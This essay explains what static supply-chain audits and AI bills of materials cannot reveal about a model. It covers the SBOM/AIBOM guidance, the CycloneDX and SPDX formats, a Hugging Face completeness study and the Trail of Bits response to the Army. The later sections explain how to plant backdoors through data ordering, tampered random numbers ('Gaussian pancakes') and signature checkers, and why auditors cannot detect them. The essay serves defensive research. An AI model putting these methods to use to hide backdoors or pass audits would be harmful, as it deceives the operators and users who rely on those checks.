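# What a static supply-chain audit of a machine-learning model cannot show

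## What a static audit examines and what decides a model's behaviour

A static supply-chain audit examines the files and documents produced in building a machine-learning model. These artefacts are the trained model, the code that trained it, configuration files, datasets, and the model card, in which the developer describes the model and its intended use. The audit is "static" because the auditor reads, compares and scans the artefacts without watching the training, repeating it or observing the model at work. The practice comes from software security, where a list of a program's parts lets a buyer find out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. Much of it applies to machine learning, since a model also depends on libraries, downloads and suppliers. But a model's behaviour comes from its training process and the settings under which it later runs, and some of what shapes that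 behaviour is not recorded in any file.

### Training and inference

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers, the weights. Training usually starts from random weights and improves them by stochastic gradient descent. The training program takes a small group of examples, a batch, and computes the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions on that batch are. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program shifts all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. In the notation of Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, one step is

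θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η∇Lₖ(θₖ)

Here θₖ stands for the weights before the step, Lₖ for the loss on batch k, ∇ for the gradient, and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch.

Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the order of the batches affects the result. Suppose a model has a single weight, starting at 0, and a learning rate of 0.5. Batch A fits best when the weight is 1 and batch B when it is −1, and the gradient equals the weight minus that best value. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.5, and B then moves it to −0.25. If B comes first, the weight ends at +0.25, even though the batches and the code are the same.

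Developers deal with this by shuffling the data. If the program picks batches at random, a batch's gradient matches the whole dataset's on average, although any single batch's gradient can differ greatly from it. The method assumes this randomness, but Shumailov and colleagues observe that in practice it is "rarely tested or enforced".

A computer generates its random numbers from a starting value, the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. In training, the seed typically fixes both the initial weights and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs without tampering, each with its own seed, at each of five model sizes. The data, code and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) stayed the same. Accuracy was similar within each size, apart from two runs of the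 largest model. Individual answers varied more. On multiple-choice science questions, agreement between models with different seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The largest model had 410 million weights, which is small by current standards, so this figure may not hold for bigger models. For models of this kind, an auditor who knows the data, code and hyperparameters can estimate the overall score but still not know how the model will answer a particular question.

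Inference is running a trained model on new input. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, and repeats. The weights stay fixed, but the output also depends on the runtime configuration, which is everything besides the weights that shapes inference. This includes numeric precision, the number of bits the machine uses for each number. The compiler and the kernels (small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip) determine the order of the arithmetic and therefore how rounding errors build up. A prompt template puts the user's question into the format the model expects, and a system prompt adds the operator's standing instructions. Sampling settings control how random the choice of each token is, and routing determines which server or version of the model handles a request.

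### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

The basic tool for checking a file at rest is the hash, a short string that a public formula computes from the file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, and for the formulas in common use, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. To add a digital signature, the signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file. Together, hashes and signatures very reliably detect whether a file was corrupted or replaced after publication.

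NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and six other countries, warns that a hash or signature verifies data only against its source and misses any change made before publication. The guidance also recommends scanning model files for malicious code and using file formats that hold only weights and cannot execute anything when loaded. Both are static checks, and they address a real danger, because people have uploaded model files with malicious content to popular sharing platforms whose security checks failed to catch them.

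Another kind of attack, data poisoning, changes a model's behaviour by tampering with what it learns from. It can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a secret condition is met, such as a particular phrase in the input. NCSC-NZ, like most of the literature, describes data poisoning as malicious modification of data. That description leaves out attacks that reorder the data without modifying it, which Shumailov and colleagues used to plant backdoors in small models.

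An auditor needs an inventory to know which files to check. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies describe a software bill of materials (SBOM) as "a nested inventory, a list of ingredients" in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The 2026 edition added a hash for each component and a signature by the inventory's author, and it notes that AI systems may need further elements. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is meant to supply these in a machine-readable inventory that also covers models and datasets. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces the idea from parts lists on First World War weapons drawings to the two main formats for software inventories, CycloneDX and SPDX, which gained fields for AI in June 2023 and October 2024 respectively. The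 G7's cybersecurity agencies adopted their own list of elements for an "SBOM for AI", which ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) presents as guidance on what buyers can reasonably expect.

There is still no settled list of what such an inventory should contain. In *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) propose a modest baseline: the name, version, hash, licence and supplier of each dataset and model, plus a full SBOM of the surrounding software. They chose items that companies can supply consistently today. The baseline has no field for data order, random seed or numeric precision. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AIBOM can show what a system is built from but "cannot fully capture the state or behavior of that system" at a given moment.

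### The dependence in two lines

Two lines sum up what a model's behaviour depends on:

```
weights = Train(data, data order, seed, code, environment)
output  = Run(weights, runtime configuration, input)
```

"Code" here includes the hyperparameters, and "environment" means the libraries, drivers and hardware used for training. The first line follows the formal definition in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), a paper on how a developer could prove to an outsider which data produced a model. The definition takes an ordered dataset and a set of settings that includes the hyperparameters, random seeds and, where possible, details of the software and hardware. It also has a term for uncontrolled noise, because at large scale two runs with identical settings do not end in exactly the same weights. The equals sign in the first line is therefore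 slightly too strong, and any check that repeats training has to allow for a small numerical difference.

| Argument | In an artefact? | What an auditor normally finds |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partly | A name, a version and perhaps a hash; for many commercial models, little or nothing |
| Data order | Rarely | Nothing in most releases; the full sequence in a few open ones |
| Seed | Sometimes | A number in a configuration file, if the developer kept and published it |
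| Code | Often | Training scripts and a list of libraries, for open releases |
| Environment | Partly | Library versions or a saved software image, seldom the exact hardware |
| Weights | Yes, for downloadable models | The complete file; nothing for a model that customers reach only over the internet |
| Runtime configuration | Partly | Default settings, which whoever runs the model can override |
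| Input | No | It arrives only when somebody uses the model |

Even extensive releases leave out some information. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a language model that its makers call fully open. The release includes saved weights from every major stage of training, the training configurations, the code and the data mixtures. A mixture gives each source's share of the data but not the order in which the data was used. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extends CycloneDX with an entry for the batch size, device and quantisation (storage of the weights in fewer bits) at inference. A file can therefore record at least some runtime settings, but the entry describes the run during which the tool wrote it, and an operator can change the settings later.

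### Project Linchpin and the Trail of Bits response

Project Linchpin is the US Army's programme for delivering AI to its intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare sensor systems. On 30 October 2023 it issued a request for information, *PEO IEW&S Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill Of Materials for AI/ML Ops* (2023), asking companies how to produce AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) automatically. DefenseScoop reported that the notice called the AIBOM "a novel concept created by Project Linchpin", although CycloneDX had added its AI fields four months earlier. The Army's version included a software bill of materials for the software that built and validated the model, a description of the model (architecture, training data, hyperparameters, intended use), and a record of where the data came from.

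In February 2024, the New York security company Trail of Bits published *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, a summary of its reply. The company welcomed AIBOMs as a natural extension of existing inventories but argued that they could not amount to a complete security audit, because many aspects of training and use "cannot be captured statically". It gave the example of an attacker controlling the order in which a model receives its training data, which an AIBOM would not show.

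*Trail of Bits's Response to PEO IEW&S Automated AIBOM RFI*, the full reply by Brown, Travers and Khlaaf, has a longer list. Besides data order, it names custom code inside a model, malicious weights that an attacker loads while the model is running, backdoors that exploit quantisation, and trade-offs such as privacy against processing time. A static audit could examine some of these but not others. Custom code sits in a file, where a scanner can at least look for it, whereas weights that arrive after the audit were never in any file the auditor saw. Data order falls somewhere between the two. The letter recommends that an AIBOM track data through its transformations so that auditors can detect attacks on ordering. "Cannot be captured" is therefore too strong for data order, since a different inventory could record it even though the Army's proposal had no place for it.

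Trail of Bits proposed three complements to cover the gaps: tools for cleaning and normalising data, anomaly detection with integrity checks, and verification of the training and inference environments. The letter expands these to nine, including safe storage formats, conventional security for the systems that carry the data, and signatures on data, models and frameworks. Neither document reports a test of how well any of them works.

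Two further objections concerned the inventory's scope. The Army's concept left out specialised hardware such as graphics processors, which can have their own flaws, including data leaks. The company wanted a hardware bill of materials to cover them. The concept also left out models that a provider hosts and customers reach only through an interface. A customer who builds on such a service has no weights to hash, and the provider may have unknowingly trained on poisoned web data. Brown and colleagues add that an AIBOM cannot tie a given prediction to a given model, so even a perfect inventory of a model cannot show whether that model produced a particular answer.

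The Army dropped the plan. On 22 April 2024 Young Bang, a senior acquisition official, told reporters that the Army would instead ask for an "AI summary card", which he compared to a baseball card with a few statistics about the algorithm, according to C4ISRNET's *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (2024). Companies had objected that the full inventory threatened their intellectual property, and the Army changed course for that reason, without answering the technical objection. Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs* reported that the Army still worried about poisoned data and hidden malware, and that it planned to test and retrain outside models in its own environment.

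### Three reasons why a property escapes

A property that "cannot be captured statically" may be unrecorded, uncheckable or unrecoverable, and each case calls for a different remedy.

A factor that shapes a model's behaviour is unrecorded when no artefact the auditor has contains it. For example, a training program can shuffle a dataset and train the model on it without saving the order, and the stored dataset's hash is the same whichever order the program used. Auditors also can't see information that developers record but keep secret. Friedman and Leiserson point out that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and its lineage as trade secrets, and recommend that inventories explicitly list such items as known unknowns. More fields and more disclosure can fix this problem, though developers may have to reveal trade secrets.

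An uncheckable property appears in the record, but nobody outside can tell whether the entry is true. Suppose a developer publishes a dataset with a correct hash, but trained the model on that dataset plus a few hundred documents that nobody else has seen. Every hash would still match. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about model cards in *AIBoMGen*, calling them "self-declared statements" unless someone outside verifies them. They extend it to tools that generate an AIBOM from a model's public page after the fact, because such a tool did not monitor the training and cannot detect a substitution or an unreported processing step. Choi and colleagues start from the same worry, that a developer could falsify a report of its own training data. Adding another field to the inventory does not solve this problem. The auditor needs evidence that does not depend on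 the developer's word, for example from a third party who watched the training run or from repeating part of it.

The hardest case for an audit is a property that nobody can recover from the artefacts, even with full access to the model's architecture and weights (white-box access). *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a trainer who runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The paper proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can distinguish the resulting model from an honest one, even when the examiner also has the training data. The proof covers certain simple kinds of model and does not automatically extend to large language models. Where it holds, publishing the random numbers would not reveal the tampering, because no feasible test can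 distinguish them from honestly drawn ones. The customer would have to supply the random numbers or have some other assurance that the trainer drew them honestly, and would need to decide this before training starts.

The reason a static audit cannot establish a property can differ between releases. Most releases do not record the order of the training data, but *SwaFlow* (2026), a fully open suite of language models, publishes it along with the training code, the configuration of every run and 386 saved training states. An auditor can hash and read the order like any other artefact. The file alone does not prove that the run followed it. To check that, an auditor can load a saved state, continue training on the listed data and compare the result with the next saved state. Most saved states are 40 billion tokens apart, so even one comparison takes a lot of computing.

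## Surveys: what published inventories record

Whether an inventory records a fact depends partly on whether the guidance and file formats have a field for it, and partly on whether anyone fills it in. Government agencies have listed what an AIBOM should contain, and one large study has measured how much information a tool can gather about nearly 98,000 public models. The guidance and formats make little provision for data order, random seeds and live settings, and inventories seldom record them.

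### The G7 minimum elements

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, announced the G7's minimum elements for an SBOM for AI on 13 May 2026. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group drew them up between August 2025 and February 2026. The 50 elements, grouped into seven clusters, are voluntary and supplement those of an ordinary SBOM.

| Cluster | Elements | What it describes | Nearest it comes to training or runtime |
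|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The inventory itself: author, signature, date, tool | Whether the author made it before, during or after the build |
| System level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, its components and data flows | Input preprocessing; outside services that the system calls |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, version, producer, hash and licence | Training techniques; hyperparameters |
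| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's origin, content, sensitivity and licence | Dataset hash; collection, cleaning and labelling steps |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware that the system runs on | Libraries, frameworks, runtime environments |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, known vulnerabilities | Filters on inputs and outputs |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security benchmarks and operating figures | Uptime, response time, load balancing |

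The "model training properties" element covers the type of learning and the methods that follow the main training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to adjust the model. It does not record the particular training run, so two models trained by the same methods on the same data but with different seeds would have identical entries. Hyperparameters appear only as an example under "model properties", next to the architecture and the number of weights. The working group did not specify whether they include the learning rate and batch size or only the model's dimensions.

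The dataset hash does not show the order of the examples in training. The suggested dataset statistics do not show it either, because a mean, variance or median does not depend on order.

"Infrastructure software" lists the firmware, libraries, frameworks and runtime environments that the system needs. A reader could learn from it which inference library a service uses, but not which numeric precision, system prompt or sampling settings the operator chose. The hardware element links to a hardware bill of materials, which Trail of Bits had asked for in 2024. It covers the machines that run the system, and the developer may have trained the model on different ones.

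Data order, seeds and live settings have no element of their own. An author could still add them, because the working group's examples are illustrative and it expects the list to grow. The general SBOM baseline from CISA and its partners has a similar gap, because it lets authors omit files that are not code, though they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files, where developers usually keep training and inference settings. The baseline also calls for a new inventory with every new build or release, but CISA and its partners acknowledge that cloud software changes so often that this could overwhelm both the producer and the operator.

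The G7 group writes that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to increase security along the supply chain, because organisations have to connect the inventory to vulnerability scanners and security advisories before it protects anything. This concession does not cover Trail of Bits' earlier objection that some properties are missing from the inventory altogether, since connecting it to a scanner would not supply them.

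### Room for training and runtime facts in CycloneDX and SPDX

The two main inventory formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. CycloneDX 1.7 became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) in December 2025, and SPDX 3.0 has reached the draft stage at the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2026).

CycloneDX and SPDX use the word "hyperparameter" differently. CycloneDX's *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* defines hyperparameters as settings that determine how a model is structured and loaded into memory before any training or inference. The named entries include the number of layers, the context length and the quantisation. One entry, dropout, does concern training, where it randomly blanks out part of the network's activity at each step. The taxonomy has no named entry for the learning rate, seed or data order. SPDX's *hyperparameter* field has the usual meaning, and its examples include the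 learning rate and batch size. A sample SPDX record gives the number of epochs as 100. Software that copied this field from one format to the other could easily put a layer count where a reader expects a learning rate.

CycloneDX has the more developed place to record a training run. According to CycloneDX, its "formulation" section describes how somebody made or deployed a component as a series of workflows, tasks and steps. The section can hold both a declared recipe for reproducing the work and an observed record of what happened. A developer could record an entire training run there, including the seed and a pointer to a file that lists the batches, but the format does not require or encourage this. In CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards*, a worked example for a fictional speech model, the base model has a link to a separate formulation file but the finished model has none.

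SPDX records training data, algorithms and techniques in a single free-text field, *informationAboutTraining*. SPDX's *Areas of Interest* describes its build profile as a way to express how software is generated and transformed. The fields for training information and hyperparameters are optional, but the conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require every AI package to have exactly one concluded licence.

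| Fact | Place in CycloneDX 1.7 | Place in SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | An entry that the author names, or the formulation | Hyperparameter entry |
| Random seed | An entry that the author names, or the formulation | Hyperparameter entry, under a name the author picks |
| Data order | The formulation, or a file it points to | Free text on training, or the build profile |
| Quantisation of the weights | Named entry | Hyperparameter entry, under a name the author picks |
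| Prompt template | Named entry | Free text |
| Settings of a live service | An "operations" inventory, which can list runtime configurations | Free text on the application |

Authors can record almost any fact in either format if they are determined enough, but inventories by different authors are hard to compare with software. One author may label the random seed "seed", another "random_state", and a third may mention the number in the middle of a paragraph. Until the formats have a standard name for each fact, an automatic audit cannot reliably tell whether an inventory includes it.

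### The Hugging Face study

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest measurement of what inventories contain in practice. The researchers collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face, a widely used model-sharing site, and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. They generated an AIBOM for each with a tool from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. The tool reads a model's public page and files, including its model card, and writes what it finds into a CycloneDX file. The researchers left gaps unfilled because they wanted to measure them.

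The same tool scores each file out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories with fixed weights and calculates

category score = (fields present ÷ fields in the category) × weight

The tool then adds up the five category scores and applies penalties. It deducts 10% of the total if two or three of the fields it lists as critical are missing, and 20% if four or more are. It deducts another 5% if five or more of the fields it lists as important, but not critical, are missing.

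| Category | Weight | Mean coverage | Mean points before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

After penalties, the mean score was 54.31 and the median 54.10. Half the scores fell between 50.90 and 58.10, and the full range was 46.60 to 68.70. The mean makes the inventories look better than they are because 20 points are for required fields, such as the format's version and the file's serial number, that any working tool fills in automatically. Nearly every file also earned the same eight points for metadata. The model card category, which would give an auditor the most information about an AI model, has the lowest coverage.

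All 97,940 files included the model's name, type, version and package identifier. A licence appeared in 73.14% of files and a link to a version-controlled code repository in 58.70%. Dataset information was present in 39.35%, hyperparameters in 25.40%, technical limitations in 16.74%, a research paper in 13.50% and a safety-risk assessment in 9.76%. Only 19 files included any figure for energy consumption. The fields for intended use, ethical considerations, performance metrics and information about training were empty in every file.

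Those zeros probably reflect the tool as much as the publishers. Model cards often describe a model's intended use and training in ordinary prose, so it would be strange if none of nearly 98,000 did. Several of the empty fields, including the one for training information, have the names of SPDX fields, although the tool writes CycloneDX files. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect which fields appear. It is safer to conclude that an organisation relying on this tool would receive no training information in those fields, whether or not the developer had published it.

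If the tool follows CycloneDX's usage, a filled hyperparameter field probably gives the model's dimensions, so the share of files that state a learning rate could be well below a quarter. The study doesn't count seeds or data order separately because the scoring has no field for either.

What a file records depends on the publisher's habits as well as the tool. Among models with both a research paper and a declared dataset, 49.04% of files listed technical limitations, compared with 7.16% among models with neither. The study reports this only as an association, but it fits the simple explanation that people who write papers also tend to write fuller model cards.

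### Filled fields can be false

The score counts whether a field is present but does not check its contents. The description field was filled in 99.99% of files, but only 211 files, or 0.22%, had more than placeholder text in it. Placeholder text is easy to spot, but if a developer enters a learning rate of 0.0003 when the run used a different one, the file gets the same credit as it would for the correct rate, and nothing in it looks odd.

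Documentation can be wrong without anyone being dishonest. The highest score went to 269 models, many of them redistributed or quantised copies of models from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A quantised copy stores different numbers from the original, so documentation carried over from the original may not describe it accurately. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 of the generated files by hand, but only to confirm that their scripts had recorded the scores correctly. They present their results as evidence about documentation, not about the models' quality or safety.

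CISA and its partners explain that the author's signature assures a recipient that the inventory arrived as its author created it, but that accuracy and completeness need other checks. They suggest comparing the inventory with source code repositories, or using tools that analyse finished programs to find missing components. Those methods can expose an unlisted software library. There is no comparably routine way to check a stated data order against finished weights, so if inventories added a field for it, recipients could be unable to verify the entry.

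The formats let authors indicate how reliable an entry is. CycloneDX has one section for declaring whether a list is complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness, and another for naming who supplied each piece of information and when. CISA and its partners ask authors to say whether a missing item is unknown to them or deliberately withheld. These details help a careful reader, but they still come from the author. Tools that generate and sign an inventory during training leave less room for mistakes than a tool that reads a web page afterwards.

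### What static audits do well

A static audit works best when the answer is in the file itself, or when the auditor can match the file against a reliable list, as is standard for known vulnerabilities. CISA and its partners say that organisations with inventories respond significantly faster to a reported flaw in a library than those without, but they give no figure. A thorough inventory can also support the conclusion that a product is unaffected because the library is not listed, provided the inventory includes the libraries that other libraries depend on. The Hugging Face results are encouraging because all 97,940 files had the name and version needed to match a model against a list of models with reported problems.

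Static audits are also well suited to finding malicious code in model files. Some file formats store a model's weights together with instructions for rebuilding the model, which a computer runs when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that install malware. A scanner reads the instructions without running them and flags any that a model shouldn't need, such as a command to contact an unknown server. Attackers can evade these scanners, so a clean result lowers the risk but doesn't rule it out.

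Static checks are well suited to licence problems because a model's licence is recorded. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a test in which a cluster of servers read each model's AIBOM before admitting it and refused a signed model because of its licence. Checking the signature alone would not have prevented that model from running. But to look for a conflict between a model's terms and those of its training data, an auditor must know at least the model's licence and its training datasets. In the Hugging Face study, 31,520 files, or 32%, included both.

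Hashes reliably detect changed files only if the hash algorithm is sound. CycloneDX 1.7 still accepts MD5 and SHA-1, two old algorithms for which researchers have shown how to create two different files with the same hash. A supplier could have one file audited and ship the other. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group recommends algorithms approved by a recognised authority, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would avoid this problem.

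Official guidance gives static checks a large role but does not rely on them alone. In joint supply-chain guidance updated in March 2026, the Australian agency ASD's ACSC (2025) tells organisations to require an AIBOM and an SBOM, or equivalent documents, and to keep a register of the model versions they have verified and approved. The agency also tells them to test each version before use and periodically afterwards, because malicious changes to a model can be hard to detect before testing.

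One of its suggestions probably relies too heavily on hashes. Developers would release a model's components with build instructions, and users would build the model themselves and verify it with a checksum, a short value calculated from the file, much like a hash. This can work when building means packaging a file or converting it to another format. But if building includes training a large model, the checksums usually wouldn't match even if the developer were honest, because repeated training runs differ slightly.

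### The reach of a survey

Surveys of inventories are a good way to find what is missing from them. They can also track change, since scoring another snapshot of Hugging Face the same way would show whether publishers and tools had improved. The existing snapshot covers 3.3% of the models on the site, and 84% of the models scored generate text. Its results may not hold for rarely downloaded models, private collections or models hosted elsewhere, including those behind many commercial services. The researchers also generated the inventories themselves from public pages. A developer with access to the training logs could write a much fuller inventory, but no one has yet measured how often developers do so.

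An auditor cannot tell from the number of empty fields how much each one matters. A missing energy figure has no effect on what a model does. A missing seed might matter only because another seed would have changed a few answers, or it might conceal deliberate tampering, and the inventory looks the same in both cases. To find out how serious such a gap can be, researchers have to work out mathematically what a dishonest trainer could hide, or change one factor at a time and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

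## Proofs: tampering that the finished weights do not reveal

When a scanner finds no backdoor in a model, a better scanner might still find one. A proof can cover every possible test, as long as its assumptions hold. Goldwasser and colleagues gave the first cryptographic proofs of this kind, and other researchers have since extended them to more kinds of model.

Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications it withheld from the company, but that check reveals little about rare inputs. The company could train the model so that changing a few unimportant digits, such as the last digits of the requested amount, gets any application approved, and then sell the trick to applicants.

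### The definition of an undetectable backdoor

The definition compares an honest trainer, who runs an agreed algorithm, with a dishonest one, who runs a different algorithm that produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can alter an input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the dishonest trainer's models from the honest trainer's.

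Suppose a test T outputs 1 to flag a model as tampered with. Its advantage is

advantage(T) = |Pr[T(tampered model) = 1] − Pr[T(honest model) = 1]|

where Pr stands for probability. A test that flags 30% of tampered models and 30% of honest ones has an advantage of 0 and is useless, while a perfect test has an advantage of 1. The definition requires the advantage of every efficient test to be negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power as n grows, where n is a security parameter that sets the size of the problem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The guarantee therefore describes a trend as models get larger and does not directly give a figure for a model of a particular size.

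A tampered model must also be about as accurate as an honestly trained one on ordinary data. If it were noticeably less accurate, measuring its accuracy would be an efficient way to detect the tampering, and the backdoor would not meet the definition.

The definition compares training procedures, so it does not classify individual files as clean or tampered. With extraordinary luck, an honest trainer could produce exactly the same weights as a dishonest one. Whether a file has a backdoor depends partly on how someone made it and what that person knows.

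Goldwasser and colleagues give two versions of the definition, which differ in how much the auditor can see. In the black-box version, the auditor can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. In the white-box version, the auditor also has the complete model, including every weight.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that a trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier that an auditor with only black-box access cannot detect. The tampered model contains a checker for digital signatures, which takes over the output whenever an input carries a valid signature. An auditor who sends queries would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual. The proof needs only the very mild assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This construction does not hide the checker in the weights, so an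 auditor who opens the file may recognise it. A static audit is therefore better than any amount of testing for this kind of backdoor.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

The white-box result concerns a simple kind of network called a random-features model. The network computes many features of an input x, each of them a wave whose position depends on a weighted sum of the input's numbers. The weights in that sum are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only how the features combine into an answer. For a yes-or-no question, the model is

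h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here gᵢ holds the random weights of feature i, ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the weighted sum, bᵢ is a random shift, and wᵢ is the feature's trained weight in the final answer. An honest trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

The dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm but draws gᵢ from a distribution that cryptographers call "Gaussian pancakes". The samples look Gaussian except along one secret direction, where they cluster in thin, evenly spaced layers. Moving an input a short way along that direction shifts every wave by a whole number of cycles plus almost exactly half a cycle, which reverses the sign of every feature and therefore the model's answer.

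The proof that auditors cannot find this pattern works by contradiction. If an efficient detector for the backdoor existed, a codebreaker could take numbers of unknown origin, either true Gaussians or pancakes, use them as the random layer and carry out the rest of the agreed training. The result would be exactly an honest model if the numbers were Gaussian and exactly a tampered one if they were pancakes, so the codebreaker could use the detector to tell which they were. But Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed in 2021 that telling the two apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems. An efficient detector would therefore yield an efficient quantum algorithm for those problems.

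A lattice is a regular grid of points formed by adding whole-number multiples of a set of basic vectors. One of the problems is to estimate the length of the shortest step between two points of the grid, and another is to find a full set of short, independent steps. Both are easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for either in many dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of them has no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on closely related assumptions.

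More documentation would not help the auditor. The file already contains the random numbers, as gᵢ and bᵢ, and anyone can compute the trained weights from them and the data. An AIBOM for this model could accurately list the dataset, code, hyperparameters and every hash.

Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption about finding hidden patterns in random data. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the random-features version in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). They found no difference from clean models in their statistical tests, but they did not try to reproduce the lattice proof.

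### Tampering that more computing power would not reveal

The 2022 proof applies only to efficient tests. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the secret direction. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed this limitation for a class of deep networks. They measure the gap between honest and tampered models by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage any test can have, however long it runs.

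Their backdoor does something different from the one in the bank example. Instead of a small change to the input that flips the answer, the key is a change z that leaves the output almost the same:

M(x + z) ≈ M(x) for every input x

The holder of the key can produce pairs of different inputs that the model barely distinguishes. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that someone could use such pairs to cause false matches or missed detections in a sensitive system.

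The network has to satisfy three constraints. Its first layer must compress n input numbers into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, using random Gaussian weights that stay frozen during training. The later layers can be trained, but together they must not stretch or shrink distances too much. This excludes many ordinary classifiers, because a layer that reduces a long list of numbers to ten category scores gives some very different lists the same scores. The inputs must also be whole numbers within a fixed range, as the pixel values of an image usually are.

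Under these constraints, the total variation distance is at most of order √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 outputs from the first layer, this gives √0.01 = 0.1. If an auditor receives one model that is equally likely to have been tampered with or not, the best possible test at that distance would be right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the logarithmic factor raises the distance to about 0.21 and the success rate to about 61%. These figures only illustrate the scale, because the bound also contains unknown constants. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exact estimates for particular network sizes to future work.

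The distance is small because honest networks of this shape already have such secret changes. A wide random layer almost certainly maps some vector z close to zero, but finding one is infeasible. The dishonest trainer chooses z first and then draws random weights that map it close to zero. This makes layers with many such vectors slightly more likely than they are in honest training. Most of the proof shows that the number of these vectors varies little from one random layer to another when m is much smaller than n. Honest and tampered files therefore have nearly the same distribution, and the main difference is that the dishonest trainer knows a z.

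The tampering leaves a faint trace, which an auditor can look for by summing the squares of all the weights in the first layer. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, the total averages 1,000,000 for an honest model and about 999,900 for a tampered one, but it typically varies by about 1,400 from model to model. An auditor using this test on a single model would be correct about 51.4% of the time. The difference would begin to become noticeable only across roughly a thousand models that the same trainer had tampered with independently. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can beat this one by more than logarithmic and constant factors.

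They also measure how much power the key gives. They define a backdoor's strength as the smallest output difference that an efficient outsider can achieve, divided by the difference that the key guarantees. A strength above 1 means that the key is worth having. Their lower bound is of order

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β)

where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. In the example, 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000, so the strength is around 10²⁷ if the later layers cause no distortion. Depth reduces it quickly. A common setting of one popular component can raise β by a factor of 100 per layer, and ten such layers would bring the bound down to roughly ten million, which is still a large advantage.

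This result's bound on detection needs no unproven assumption, but its claim that outsiders cannot find equally close pairs depends on lattice problems being hard.

The experiments are small. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a first layer that compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output reached about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for linear models. This shows that a network can satisfy the constraints and still learn something useful. But at this size √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the guarantee would be weak even if the unknown constants were favourable.

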